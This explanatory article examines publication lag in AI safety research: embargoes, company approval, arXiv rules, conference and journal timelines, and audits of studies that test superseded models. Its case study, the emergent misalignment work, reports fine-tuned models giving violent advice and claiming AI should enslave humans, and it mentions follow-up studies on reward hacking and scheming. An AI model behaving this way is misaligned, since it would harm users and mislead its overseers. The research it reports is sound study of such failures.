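# Publication delays and embargoes in AI safety research

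## How a safety finding becomes public, and how the delay is measured

AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it, seldom publish a result as soon as they get it. They check it and write it up, and many then wait for an employer's permission, a journal's decision, or a fix to the product in which they found a flaw. Publication lag is the time between obtaining a result and the moment outsiders can read it, and in this field it ranges from days to years. Besides ordinary work, the lag can include an embargo, an agreed or imposed period during which nobody may make a finished result public.

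When publication is delayed, two groups may spend months on the same experiment without knowing of each other, and a company may keep selling a system whose weakness only a handful of people know about. Delay can also prevent harm, for instance by keeping a working attack out of circulation until a defense exists. Weighing these effects requires knowing how long the delay was, and its measured length depends heavily on which dates are used as the start and end.

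### From the experiment to the proceedings

In a hypothetical case, an AI company releases a language model on October 1. By January 10, a team at the company has found that the model follows its safety rules more closely when its instructions contain signs that it is being tested.

The date of a result is partly a matter of judgment. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, describes its routine on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff set up access to a new model, adjust the software around it on a small set of tasks, and then run it six times on every task in a larger set, about a thousand runs in all. Those runs could in theory finish in about a day, but equipment breaks, some tasks need fixing, and several people check suspicious runs for cheating, so the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. METR therefore has an early number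 before it has one it will stand behind. The researchers control the pace of this stage, within the limits of their computing budget and their access to the model.

The authors also control the writing stage, which includes making figures, comparing the results with earlier work and, usually, running extra experiments that colleagues ask for after reading a draft. The imagined team finishes writing on March 1.

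Because the authors work for a company, their paper now goes to company approval, an internal review it must pass before they may release it. University researchers mostly skip this stage, unless they have signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal specified information, in return for access to something confidential. The company decides how long approval takes and what must be removed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an outside evaluation, gives some idea of how much can be removed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had also secured the right to say that material had been redacted and whether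 its findings relied on that material. In the imagined case, the company approves the paper on March 31, after the authors delete a paragraph about training methods.

If outsiders could exploit a finding, researchers may add a step called coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maker of the flawed system first and publish after a fix or a set period. This gives the maker some control over the publication date. How much control depends on whether the period has a fixed end.

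The paper next becomes a preprint, which is a paper posted publicly before or without peer review, usually on the server arXiv. arXiv itself adds little delay. Under the timetable in its help page *Availability of submissions*, a paper submitted by 2 p.m. US Eastern time on a Tuesday goes public at 8 p.m. the same day, and one submitted late on a Friday waits until Monday. Volunteer moderators check that a submission is scholarly and in the right category, but they don't judge whether its conclusions are correct. If they want more time, they put it on hold. Another help page, *Why is my submission on Hold?*, gives 48 hours as the usual limit for resolving a hold, though that figure dates from before the surge in papers in 2026.

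The flood of submissions has made posting a preprint less automatic. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reported 40,363 submissions to arXiv in September 2026, about twice the number two years earlier, and announced a temporary limit from October 1. Each author may now submit two new papers per calendar month, so a very productive author may have to hold a finished paper back for some weeks. Submissions still rose to 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Some safety writing is affected more by another rule. According to the technology news site The Decoder, arXiv's computer science section takes review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer reviewed and accepted them. The imagined team's paper is experimental, so it can still be posted at once,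 and it appears on April 2. If the team had written an argument about what companies should do, it would have had to find another website or wait for peer review.

Peer review is the assessment of a paper by other researchers before a journal or conference accepts it. Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, which set fixed submission deadlines and reject a large share of submissions. Organizers control the calendar, reviewers advise on acceptance, and authors control how fast they revise. A rejected paper usually goes to the next suitable conference, where the wait starts again. Journals take submissions year-round and may ask for several rounds of revision. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) found a median of 137 days between a journal's receipt of a manuscript and online publication for articles that compare or test language models. Many of those articles were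 on medical questions, and few if any were on safety. The interval includes the authors' revisions and the publisher's production work, so reviewers account for only part of it.

The last stage is formal publication, when the accepted paper appears in a journal or a conference's proceedings on a date the publisher picks. Many journals put an article online well before the issue it is assigned to, so Gabashvili uses the first online date wherever the records allow. The imagined team submits to a conference in May, hears in September that the reviewers like the paper, and sees it in the proceedings on December 1.

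### Three clocks

How late was the finding? The case gives at least three defensible answers.

| Clock | Question it answers | Imagined case |
|---|---|---|
| Result to first public version | How long did outsiders go without the finding? | January 10 to April 2: 82 days |
| First public version to peer-reviewed version | How long could people read the finding before it had passed formal review? | April 2 to December 1: 243 days |
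| Release of the tested model to publication | How old was the system when the study of it came out? | October 1 to April 2: 183 days; to December 1: 426 days |

Publication lag is the hardest delay to measure, because papers seldom record when the work was done. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited academic tests of language models in applied fields and found that only 18.4 percent of the papers they could read in full gave the date of the evaluation. Gabashvili likewise could not establish when research began for most studies. Outsiders therefore usually cannot tell whether a team worked slowly or finished early and held back its result, unless someone involved gives the dates.

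The arXiv date is sometimes too late to mark the end of the first clock. *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023), a study of computer science papers on arXiv, reports that authors upload many papers there after formal publication. For those papers, the clock should stop at the publication date of the journal or conference version.

The second measure of delay runs from preprint to peer-reviewed publication, so the finding is already public. Readers still lack assurance that independent reviewers have checked it, which matters more to a regulator or a journalist than to a specialist who can judge the methods alone. *The potential of preprints to accelerate scholarly communication* (2013) found a median delay of five to eight months between arXiv and journal publication in biology and in library and information science, with no significant shortening over the years.

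One of METR's own papers illustrates the second clock. It introduced the time horizon, the time skilled humans need for tasks that an AI model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) posted the preprint in March 2025, with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as their example of a frontier model, one of the most capable then available. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the peer-reviewed version for NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference held that December, instead uses OpenAI's o3, which has a time horizon of around 110 minutes. Despite this update, someone who read only the conference version would have missed a more capable model that METR had already measured. METR's log of measurements lists o3 under April 16 and the newer GPT-5, at about 2 hours 17 minutes, under August 6.

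The third measure is model age, the time between a model's release and the publication of a study that tested it. Where a study covers several models, Gabashvili uses the newest, so the others may be much older. The large surveys mostly rely on model age because it is easy to compute, since companies announce releases and publishers date papers. However, it is a poor measure of secrecy or slowness. A team that starts testing a two-year-old model on Monday and posts its results on Friday has a publication lag of less than a week and a model age of two years. Much of a model's age can also build up before the paper is submitted. In Gabashvili's sample, the median model age at submission was 299 days.

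A high model age often means that the company has since released a newer model in the same line as the one the study tested. Gabashvili cautions that a successor does not invalidate the earlier finding. The newer model may have the same weakness, and someone has to test it to find out.

### The same delay in a faster field

A six-month delay is harmless in a field that changes little in six months. Tracking change in AI requires a measure of the systems themselves, and the most convenient one available is the time horizon. METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time the task takes a person. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50 percent chance of success. This length reflects the difficulty of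 the task, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need far less than two hours to do a two-hour task.

METR's 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If growth continues at that rate throughout a delay, the horizon at the end of the delay is larger than at the start by a factor of

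2^(delay in months / 3.6)

The table shows this calculation for three delays, with the slower seven-month pace for comparison. Security researchers usually give a software maker ninety days to fix a flaw, an embargo at Google DeepMind lasts six months, and eleven months is a long wait for a journal.

| Delay | Growth if horizons double every 7 months | Growth if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
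| 90 days | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| Six months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| Eleven months | 3 times | 8 times |

When a rule fixes a delay in days or months, models therefore change more during that delay than they did when the rule was written. The best models' horizons now grow as much in six months as they did in nearly twelve at the older pace. In the imagined case, they would have grown about fifteenfold between the release of the tested model and the conference proceedings.

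The formula measures how much the systems have changed, not how outdated a finding has become. The hypothetical team's result might hold for every model of the next five years or fail with the next release, and the growth factor would be the same either way.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's figures to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The horizons moved by a factor of 2.3 in either direction under one assumption, but the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. This supports the growth factor, which depends only on the doubling time because the starting horizon cancels out of the formula. An error of 10 percent in the 3.6 months would put the growth over eleven months between about 7 and 10.5 times. ErnestScribbler leaves open the possibility that METR recruited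 stronger people for the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while beyond 30 minutes difficulty climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An eightfold rise in time horizons in 2026, when they are long, probably reflects more progress than an eightfold rise did when they were a few minutes.

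Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the more basic objection that benchmark tasks are tidier than real research. Naam compared estimates extrapolated from METR's measure with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and the gap was growing. The formula would still hold if the gap were constant, but a growing gap means that practical ability doubles more slowly than every 3.6 months, so the factors in the table are too high for findings about AI in everyday work.

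### Reasons for waiting

People who hold a result back give five main reasons.

- Checking for error: a mistake is cheaper to fix before publication than after others have built on it.
- Preventing misuse: some results are information hazards, risks of harm that arise from spreading true information, such as a working recipe for getting past a model's safeguards.
- Protecting trade secrets: Anthropic described its redactions to METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."
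- Legal risk: a paper may breach an NDA or expose its authors or their employer to a lawsuit.
- Credit: researchers compete for priority, the credit for being first to publish a result, and while the fear that a rival will scoop them (publish first) makes many of them hurry, others keep a finding quiet until they have the follow-up work ready too.

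## The emergent misalignment paper: from preprint to Nature

The emergent misalignment paper was made public as a preprint in February 2025, eleven months before Nature published an article on the finding in January 2026. In that time, other groups repeated the result, extended it and partly explained it.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security holes and no warning about them. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give violent advice and assert that AI should enslave humans in reply to questions unrelated to programming. On a set of selected questions, it gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Training on the same insecure code had no similar effect when the users in the examples explicitly asked for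 it, for instance for teaching.

### The dates

| Date | Event | Days after preprint |
|---|---|---|
| January 30, 2025 | Paper deadline of ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning | 26 days before |
| February 25 | Preprint public by this date | 0 |
| April 18 | Nature receives the article | 52 |
| July 15 | The authors present the paper at ICML | 140 |
| November 19 | Nature accepts the article | 267 |
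| January 14, 2026 | Nature publishes it online | 323 |

The preprint was public by February 25, when the blogger Willison (2025) quoted its abstract. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) lists Nature's dates on its first page. The earlier paper had both a talk and a poster at ICML.

The authors therefore wrote two papers, and both passed peer review. ICML's deadline fell almost four weeks before the preprint appeared, so its reviewers may have had the paper before the public did. ICML announced its decisions on May 1, about nine weeks after the preprint. The eleven months from preprint to Nature article include a second review, of a longer article with more experiments, so they don't show that review takes eleven months. Nature took 271 days from receipt to online publication, which is slow even for a journal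 and about twice Gabashvili's median for articles on language models.

The Nature article reports misaligned answers in about half of cases with "the most recent GPT-4.1", but GPT-4.1 was no longer OpenAI's newest model when the article came out. METR had evaluated GPT-5 five months earlier. The authors had been more precise with the referees, telling them that GPT-4.1 was the newest OpenAI model available for fine-tuning.

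### Follow-up studies during the review

Betley and colleagues cite at least six substantial follow-ups that appeared as preprints while Nature was considering their article:

- **June 2025:** Turner and colleagues, in *Model organisms for emergent misalignment*, produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips for extreme sports. Up to 40 percent of answers were misaligned.
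- **June 2025:** Soligo and colleagues, in *Convergent linear representations of emergent misalignment*, found a pattern in a model's internal activity that they could remove to suppress the misbehavior.
- **June 2025:** Chua and colleagues, in *Thought crime*, extended the result to reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer.
- **June 2025:** Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Persona features control emergent misalignment*, traced the behavior to internal features, among them one for a "toxic persona". Further training on a small number of harmless examples greatly reduced it.
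- **July 2025:** Chen and colleagues, in *Persona vectors*, raised and lowered the level of misalignment by adding to or subtracting from a model's internal activity.
- **August 2025:** Taylor and colleagues, in *School of reward hacks*, got misaligned behavior from models that they had trained to cheat on harmless tasks.

Owain Evans, who supervised the original work, co-wrote three of these papers (Chua, Chen and Taylor), so they are not fully independent confirmation. The other three are by different teams and came out before the ICML talk. A little over seven months after the preprint, the original team counted 72 citations on Google Scholar. If they had withheld the finding until Nature published it, most of this work would presumably have started in 2026.

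### What the referees changed

Nature publishes its referees' reports and the authors' replies, so readers can use the *Peer Review File* for this article to see what review added. The article presents three groups of experiments as new since the earlier work: fine-tuning on sequences of numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, tracking a model during training, and testing base models, which haven't been trained to behave as assistants. All three were already in the version the referees first read, so review didn't prompt them.

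Peer review did prompt some checks. One referee asked for controls on the numbers experiment, so the authors trained models on numbers that GPT-4o had produced without an instruction to be evil. Those models showed almost no misalignment, which strengthens the case that the sinister numbers caused the misalignment in the original experiment. The same referee asked whether the effect depended on temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The authors found misalignment at every setting they tested. They also rewrote the introduction to distinguish two problems that the referee had treated as one. A model with broken safeguards obeys harmful requests, whereas the insecure-code model still refuses most of them but gives harmful answers to innocent ones.

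The referee's larger demands had less effect. The referee wanted tests in other subject areas, an explanation of the mechanism and an evaluation of defenses. For most of these, the authors pointed to the follow-up preprints, and Nature's editor agreed that they could cite those experiments instead of repeating them. The journal article's claim that its findings generalize therefore rests partly on papers that had not been peer reviewed.

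The preprint had already made the term "emergent misalignment" hard to change by the time of peer review. The referee objected that "emergent" has an established meaning in the study of complex systems and proposed "narrow-to-wide misalignment". The authors answered that changing the term would be "impractical" because later publications already used it. When the referee pressed the point, the authors also defended "emergent" by citing its use in AI for abilities that appear only in larger models. The title in Nature omits the word, but the text keeps it.

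In the second and last round of reports, the first referee recommended acceptance and the other still had "substantial reservations". Neither had found an error that invalidated the central result. The Nature version reports the same finding as the preprint, but with better controls and a clearer description.

Review changed the paper on DeepSeek-R1, a mathematics and coding model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, more. The paper wasn't about safety, but its readers included people trying to judge the model's risks. DeepSeek posted a preprint in January 2025, and Nature published the reviewed version on September 17, about eight months later. By then people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In response to referees, DeepSeek toned down language that made the model sound human and gave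 more detail about its training data and safety. The company also denied to them that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, as media reports had suggested. In the supplementary material, DeepSeek disclosed for the first time that training R1 had cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model.

Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the referees, told Science News that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand" (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*). However, the company kept its training data private. In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, an AI governance researcher argued that serious problems remained after review, and called for mandatory documentation of data and independent audits.

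### The conference calendar

The three largest general machine-learning conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). The dates below come from NeurIPS and ICLR themselves, except ICLR's opening day, which comes from AI Scholar's *2026 The Fourteenth International Conference on Learning Representations*. The ICML row is for 2025, the year of the emergent misalignment paper.

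| Conference | Papers due | Decisions | Main program opens | Deadline to decision | Deadline to conference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2025 | January 30 | May 1 | July 15 | 91 days | 166 days |
| ICLR 2026 | September 24, 2025 | January 22 | April 23 | 120 days | 211 days |
| NeurIPS 2026 | May 6 | September 24 | December 9 | 141 days | 217 days |

These times apply to a paper that is ready on the day of the deadline and accepted on its first submission. Rejection adds a long delay, partly because the conference calendars fit together badly. NeurIPS announced its 2026 decisions on September 24, and full papers for ICLR 2027 were due on September 25, with abstracts due a week earlier. A team that NeurIPS rejected had one day to act on the reviews. If it made the deadline and ICLR keeps to last year's timetable, it will get its next decision in January, more than eight months after it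 first submitted.

The queue matters to far more safety researchers than it used to. The three conferences accepted 9 safety papers in 2019. In 2026, ICLR and ICML alone accepted 999, or 8.3 percent of all their papers, bringing the total since 2019 to 2,328. A language model identified the safety papers from their titles and abstracts, so these counts are approximate. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is the largest topic, with 657 papers.

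### Does peer review still matter?

In Transformer's article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Adam Gleave, founder of the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, said that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference. On this view, peer review is a formality because the field has already judged the work. The emergent misalignment case supports this view fairly well. Researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all built on the preprint before Nature accepted the article, and their experiments addressed the referee's questions about other subject areas better than the paper's revisions did.

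Defenders of review reply that researchers in a field who check one another's work informally will miss whatever they are all inclined to overlook. Transformer describes AI safety as a small community whose funders, researchers and friends overlap. It quotes critics of research on scheming (AI systems that covertly pursue their own goals), who warn that worried researchers may over-interpret signs of "rogue" behavior. Outside referees at least don't answer to an AI company's managers, and a former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that, inside the company, claims about how good AI will be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides.

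In 2021, NeurIPS tested whether its referees judge consistently, which is one part of judging well. The organizers sent each of 882 randomly chosen papers, a tenth of the submissions, to two independent committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) reported in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* that the committees reached different verdicts on 23 percent of the papers. That figure understates the disagreement over which papers to accept, because most papers are rejected by both committees. If each committee accepts 25 papers in 100 and they disagree on 23, each has accepted 11 or 12 that the other rejected, so nearly half of the accepted list would change if the conference ran its review again. Committees that chose 25 papers by lottery would disagree on 37 or 38, so reviewers do better than a lottery, but not by a wide margin.

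The experiment measured agreement about which papers should be accepted, and a committee can reject a correct paper because it seems dull. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often reviewers catch mistakes. It is stronger evidence that a rejection doesn't mean a paper is wrong and that an acceptance is at most a modest recommendation.

Peer review has probably worsened since 2021, as submissions have grown and reviewers have begun to delegate reviews to chatbots. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang et al., 2024) estimated that language models had written or substantially altered between 6.5 and 16.9 percent of the review text at several AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. Pangram Labs estimated that 21 percent of reviews for ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-written, though the company sells detection software and benefits if the problem looks large. Neither figure shows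 that the AI-written reviews were worse, but they do mean that an author who waits four months for expert judgment may not get it. Some safety researchers have responded by starting a journal that aims to review papers in about a month.

The other half of the defense concerns readers who can't judge a paper for themselves. *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (Suh, Bang and Han, 2025) observes that American policy documents, including the federal AI Risk Management Framework, cite preprints, while the European Union's regulatory texts still rely heavily on peer-reviewed work. If that is right, a safety finding can reach European law months later than it reaches American guidance. However, the evidence is thin, because the observation rests on a handful of documents. The study's data measure how often academic papers on AI policy cite arXiv, which is weak evidence of what officials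 read. Journal publication does bring a finding to a wider public through the press. Springer Nature issued a press release for the emergent misalignment article, and Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* sent it to journalists with comments from outside experts.

The two Nature papers suggest that peer review is more valuable when outsiders cannot check a paper's claims themselves. Betley and colleagues released their data and code, so anyone with a modest budget could repeat the experiment, and several teams did within four months. For a paper like that, formal review adds polish and some useful controls. Other laboratories could also imitate DeepSeek's general method, but they could not find out what R1 had cost or what data DeepSeek had used to train it. Only someone who could withhold publication could ask for those details and expect an answer. Safety papers from AI companies often resemble the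 DeepSeek paper, because they report on unreleased models or internal systems.

### arXiv's rule on surveys and position papers

arXiv's requirement that computer science surveys and position papers (arguments for a view or a policy) pass peer review first dates from October 31, 2025, when arXiv announced it in *Attention Authors* (2025). Until then moderators had accepted such papers at their discretion, as HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* explains. Authors must now supply proof of acceptance, and The Decoder reports that arXiv will probably reject a paper without it. The volunteer moderators were facing a flood of these papers, many of them AI-generated.

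The rule would apply to a survey of the studies that followed the emergent misalignment preprint, or to an argument, based on those studies, that companies should screen fine-tuning data. NeurIPS has a separate track for position papers, but if that track follows the main conference's calendar, a paper submitted in May can't go on arXiv until late September. Many arguments about safety have little chance of reaching arXiv through a conference. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference count, 26 were on policy and governance and 8 were on strategy and forecasting.

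Authors can still publish the same day on their own websites or on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers post, so the rule delays a paper's appearance on arXiv more than it delays access to its ideas. The delay most hurts people who don't follow the forum, including the academics and officials whom surveys and policy arguments are usually meant to reach.

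## Studies that test superseded language models

A preprint avoids the wait for journal publication, but the model it describes may already be old when it appears. Five audits have measured this problem, most by model age. They mostly cover studies in medicine and other applied fields, such as tests of whether a chatbot can diagnose a rash, and none gives a separate figure for AI safety research.

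### Five audits

Gabashvili collected 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 28, 2026, that tested general-purpose language models against one another, a benchmark or human performance. Nearly nine in ten are journal articles. The newest model tested in each publication had a median age of 474 days, almost sixteen months. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the best models' time horizons would grow about twentyfold in that period.

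Most of the tested models also had a successor by the time of publication. Among publications for which Gabashvili could identify a successor, it was already out in 69 percent of cases in 2023 and 97 percent in 2026. A successor counts even if it came out the day before the study, so when companies release models every few months, even a quick study will often cover a superseded model. The rise since 2023 is partly an artifact. ChatGPT came out in late November 2022, so a 2023 study could hardly test an old chatbot. Gabashvili also took nearly all the 2023 publications from existing reviews, but nearly all the 2026 ones from new database searches.

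The figure for medicine looks reliable. Gabashvili cites an analysis of 5,343 medical papers by Kim, Landman and Sundaram in the Journal of Endourology, which found that the median model age was 14.2 months and that newer releases were available for 94 percent of the papers. The 1,426 health-related publications in Gabashvili's own sample have the same median, though the two samples may share many papers.

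Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, mapped 11,628 records from PubMed, the main index of medical research, and could date the model named in about half of them. The mean age of those models rose from about four months in early 2023 to eighteen months in the second quarter of 2026. Some of this increase is automatic, because a model that gets no new versions ages by a month every month. If researchers had kept testing the same mix of model families as in 2023, the mean would have reached almost 33 months. Their move to newer models offset a little over half of that projected increase.

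The smallest audit, *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026), covers 40 publications that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The median model age was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. But in three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026, the newest models were between 455 and 722 days old. Iacono picked the publications by hand for variety, coded them alone and produced the paper in two days with the help of a chatbot. The medians therefore can't be generalized to the field.

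Gringras and Salahshoor compared models by capability instead of age, because models released on the same day can differ greatly in ability. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, to measure how far each tested model fell below the best one available at the time of the test. A language model selected and coded the papers, and two people checked a sample. The median gap across the 12,668 papers that could be scored was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 on the index, and the later, higher-tier Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9.

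That number depends heavily on a guess. Few papers say when the authors ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date six months before publication for the rest. They also tried other assumptions:

| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap in points |
|---|---|
| None | 14.84 |
| Six months | 10.45 |
| One year | 3.83 |

Among the 746 papers that stated their test date and could be scored, the median gap was 3.52. Authors who report dates may be more careful and choose better models. Another explanation is that the six-month assumption may be too short. It roughly matches the time these papers took from submission to publication, which leaves no time for analysis, writing or an earlier rejection. Many teams probably ran their tests well before that, when the best available model was weaker, so the true gap at the time of testing would be smaller than 10.45.

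The top row of the table sets the test date to the day of publication, so the gap is the difference between the tested model and the best one readers could use that day. For a typical paper, the gap is about 15 points, nearly twice the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Part of it arises because researchers chose a cheaper model, such as GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o was already available, and no change in publishing would remove that part.

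None of these figures can be applied directly to safety research. Even among the applied fields that Gringras and Salahshoor studied, the median gap ranged from 3.09 points for scientific reasoning to 12.63 for education. Safety researchers usually post preprints, and in every audit that compared the two, preprints tested much newer models than journal articles did. In Gabashvili's sample, the median model age was 218 days for preprints and 504.5 days for journal articles. Some safety researchers also work at the companies that make the models and can test them before release. But many safety experiments require retraining a model or examining its internals, which companies often don't let outsiders do with their newest systems. The emergent misalignment preprint tested GPT-4o when it was about nine and a half months old. That is older than the median for preprints in Gabashvili's sample,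 but one paper is weak evidence about the whole field.

### Whether faster review would help

If journals cause most of the delay, faster review should fix it. Gabashvili examined this by splitting the age of each model in two:

model age at publication = model age at submission + time from submission to publication

The calculation requires the date on which the journal received the article, which was available for 556 of the 1,622 journal articles. Gabashvili excluded 11 whose newest model came out after submission (the authors had presumably added it during revision), leaving 545. The median was 299 days for the first interval and 137 days for the second. Medians of two parts need not add up to the median of the whole. The first interval was longer in 77 percent of the articles.

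Of 538 articles with usable dates and an identifiable successor to the model they tested, 494 (92 percent) came out after the successor did. In 398 of those 494 cases (80.6 percent), the successor was already available at submission. Even if every journal had published each article on the day it arrived, those 398, or 74 percent of the 538, would still have appeared after the successor. Gabashvili concludes that faster review alone could do only a limited amount to keep published evidence current.

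Of the 140 articles submitted while their model was still the latest in its line, 96 (more than two thirds) were published after a successor came out. Faster review could help such studies a good deal, including safety evaluations of new systems. It would do nothing for a study of GPT-3.5 submitted in 2026, because that model was superseded long before submission.

The split also makes journals look faster than they are, because the first interval includes any time the article spent at journals that rejected it. Suppose a team submits an article when its model is 100 days old. The first journal rejects it after 150 days, and a second journal receives it the same day and publishes it 137 days later. The published dates will show that the model was 250 days old at submission and that processing took 137 days, but journals held the article for 287 of the 387 days. Nobody knows how common this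 is in Gabashvili's sample, since journals don't print the dates of earlier rejections.

Only a third of the journal articles in the sample had a submission date, and journals that publish these dates may be faster or slower than those that don't. The sample also leaves out the slowest articles, because many of those submitted in 2025 and 2026 have not been published yet.

Gabashvili checked whether slow research, rather than slow publishing, explained how old the models were at submission. If it did, studies that used human graders should test older models than studies that used automatic scoring, and complicated evaluations should test older models than simple ones. Neither difference was statistically significant after adjustment. This is weak evidence, because Gabashvili couldn't determine who or what did the grading in 60 percent of cases.

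The language models tested in preprints had a median age of 218 days at posting, 81 days less than those in journal articles at submission. Earlier rejections of the journal articles could explain this difference, since authors can post a preprint before any journal has seen it, but so could a preference for newer models among people who post preprints. The two groups contain different papers, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when the analysis also accounted for which language model each paper tested.

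In Bin Tareaf and colleagues' sample, the median randomized trial, in which researchers assign people at random to use or not use a system, tested a model that was 21 months old. The median preprint tested one that was three months old. Among studies of model families that companies were still developing, trials tested models no older than those in other studies. The overall difference arose because 62 percent of trials tested a discontinued family, compared with 16 percent of preprints. Bin Tareaf and colleagues infer that trials test old models mainly because of which models researchers choose, not because trials take long.

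This inference is flawed because it treats some slow trials as poor choices of model. A team that began a trial with GPT-3.5 in early 2023 chose a current model, but if the trial took two years, that model's family had been discontinued by publication, and the analysis counts it as a poor choice. Sorting trials by whether their models were still under development therefore hides some of the effect of slow trials. The comparison also rests on only 22 trials of models from active families. Testing dates would settle the matter by showing whether a team picked an old model or picked a new one and then waited.

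### Old models and outdated conclusions

A study of an old model can still be right. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the evaluations, so they do not know how many results would change on a better system. They did test whether papers reach negative conclusions about AI because they use weaker models. The capability gap was 0.29 points smaller for negative papers than for positive ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

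Iacono proposes judging individual claims, rather than whole papers, by their "claim currency", the extent to which the evidence still supports a conclusion after the models, their tools or the products around them have changed. The table lists Iacono's four types of claim, each with an invented example from safety research.

| Type of claim | How quickly it is likely to go out of date | Invented example |
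|---|---|---|
| Current capability or ranking | Quickly, after a major new release | No model can copy itself to another server |
| Behavior of a deployed product | Quickly, after a change to the model, its tools or company policy | The chatbot refuses 95 percent of requests for malware |
| Error patterns and mechanisms | It varies, and a pattern may persist while the score changes | Models trained to cheat on one task also cheat on others |
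| Effects on people and institutions | Often slowly | Programmers check code less carefully when a chatbot wrote it |

Iacono presents these categories as a proposal, and nobody has yet tested whether claims of each type go out of date at the expected rate. Capability claims can change greatly between models. According to company figures, GPT-4o solved 33.2 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and GPT-5 solved 74.9 percent. The two evaluations used different prompts and tools, so not all of the increase is due to the model.

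In the emergent misalignment work, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 20 percent for GPT-4o in the preprint to about half for GPT-4.1 in the Nature article. Anyone who had cited the first figure as the rate for OpenAI's models in general would have understated GPT-4.1's rate by a factor of more than two. The broader claim, that narrow training on bad examples can cause misbehavior in unrelated areas, held on GPT-4.1 and in follow-up studies with other models and other kinds of training data. In Iacono's terms, the rate describes how particular models behave, while the broader claim is about an error pattern.

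Model capabilities mostly increase, so a finding that a model can do something dangerous will usually hold for its successors, but a finding that it can't may not hold for the next release. Officials should therefore be more cautious about relying on old reassuring results than on old alarming ones. This doesn't apply to behavior such as refusing harmful requests, because a new model may have better or worse safeguards.

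### Dates, versions and reruns

The easiest remedy is to include a date in each claim. Iacono contrasts "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" with "Large language models achieve 68%". The second claim may already be false when the paper comes out, while the first will still be true. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 percent of abstracts state their conclusions about AI or language models in general, a practice that has become more common each year. Adding a date takes a few more words and keeps readers from mistaking an old result for a current one, though they still won't know what a current model would do.

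The next step is to name the exact model, because a company can change the system behind a product such as ChatGPT without changing the product's name. Only 7 of Iacono's 40 publications gave a dated version or something equally precise. Bin Tareaf and colleagues also accepted an access date or a technical setting, and found that the share of records meeting this looser standard rose from 38 percent in 2023 to 74 percent in 2026. Randomized trials did worst among the experimental designs, at 50 percent, even though CONSORT-AI, a reporting guideline for trials of AI systems, already requires the version. This suggests that an unenforced guideline isn't enough. Selective journals seem to do better. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 papers in leading medical journals, in which 96.9 percent gave the model version but only 50.9 percent gave the date of the queries.

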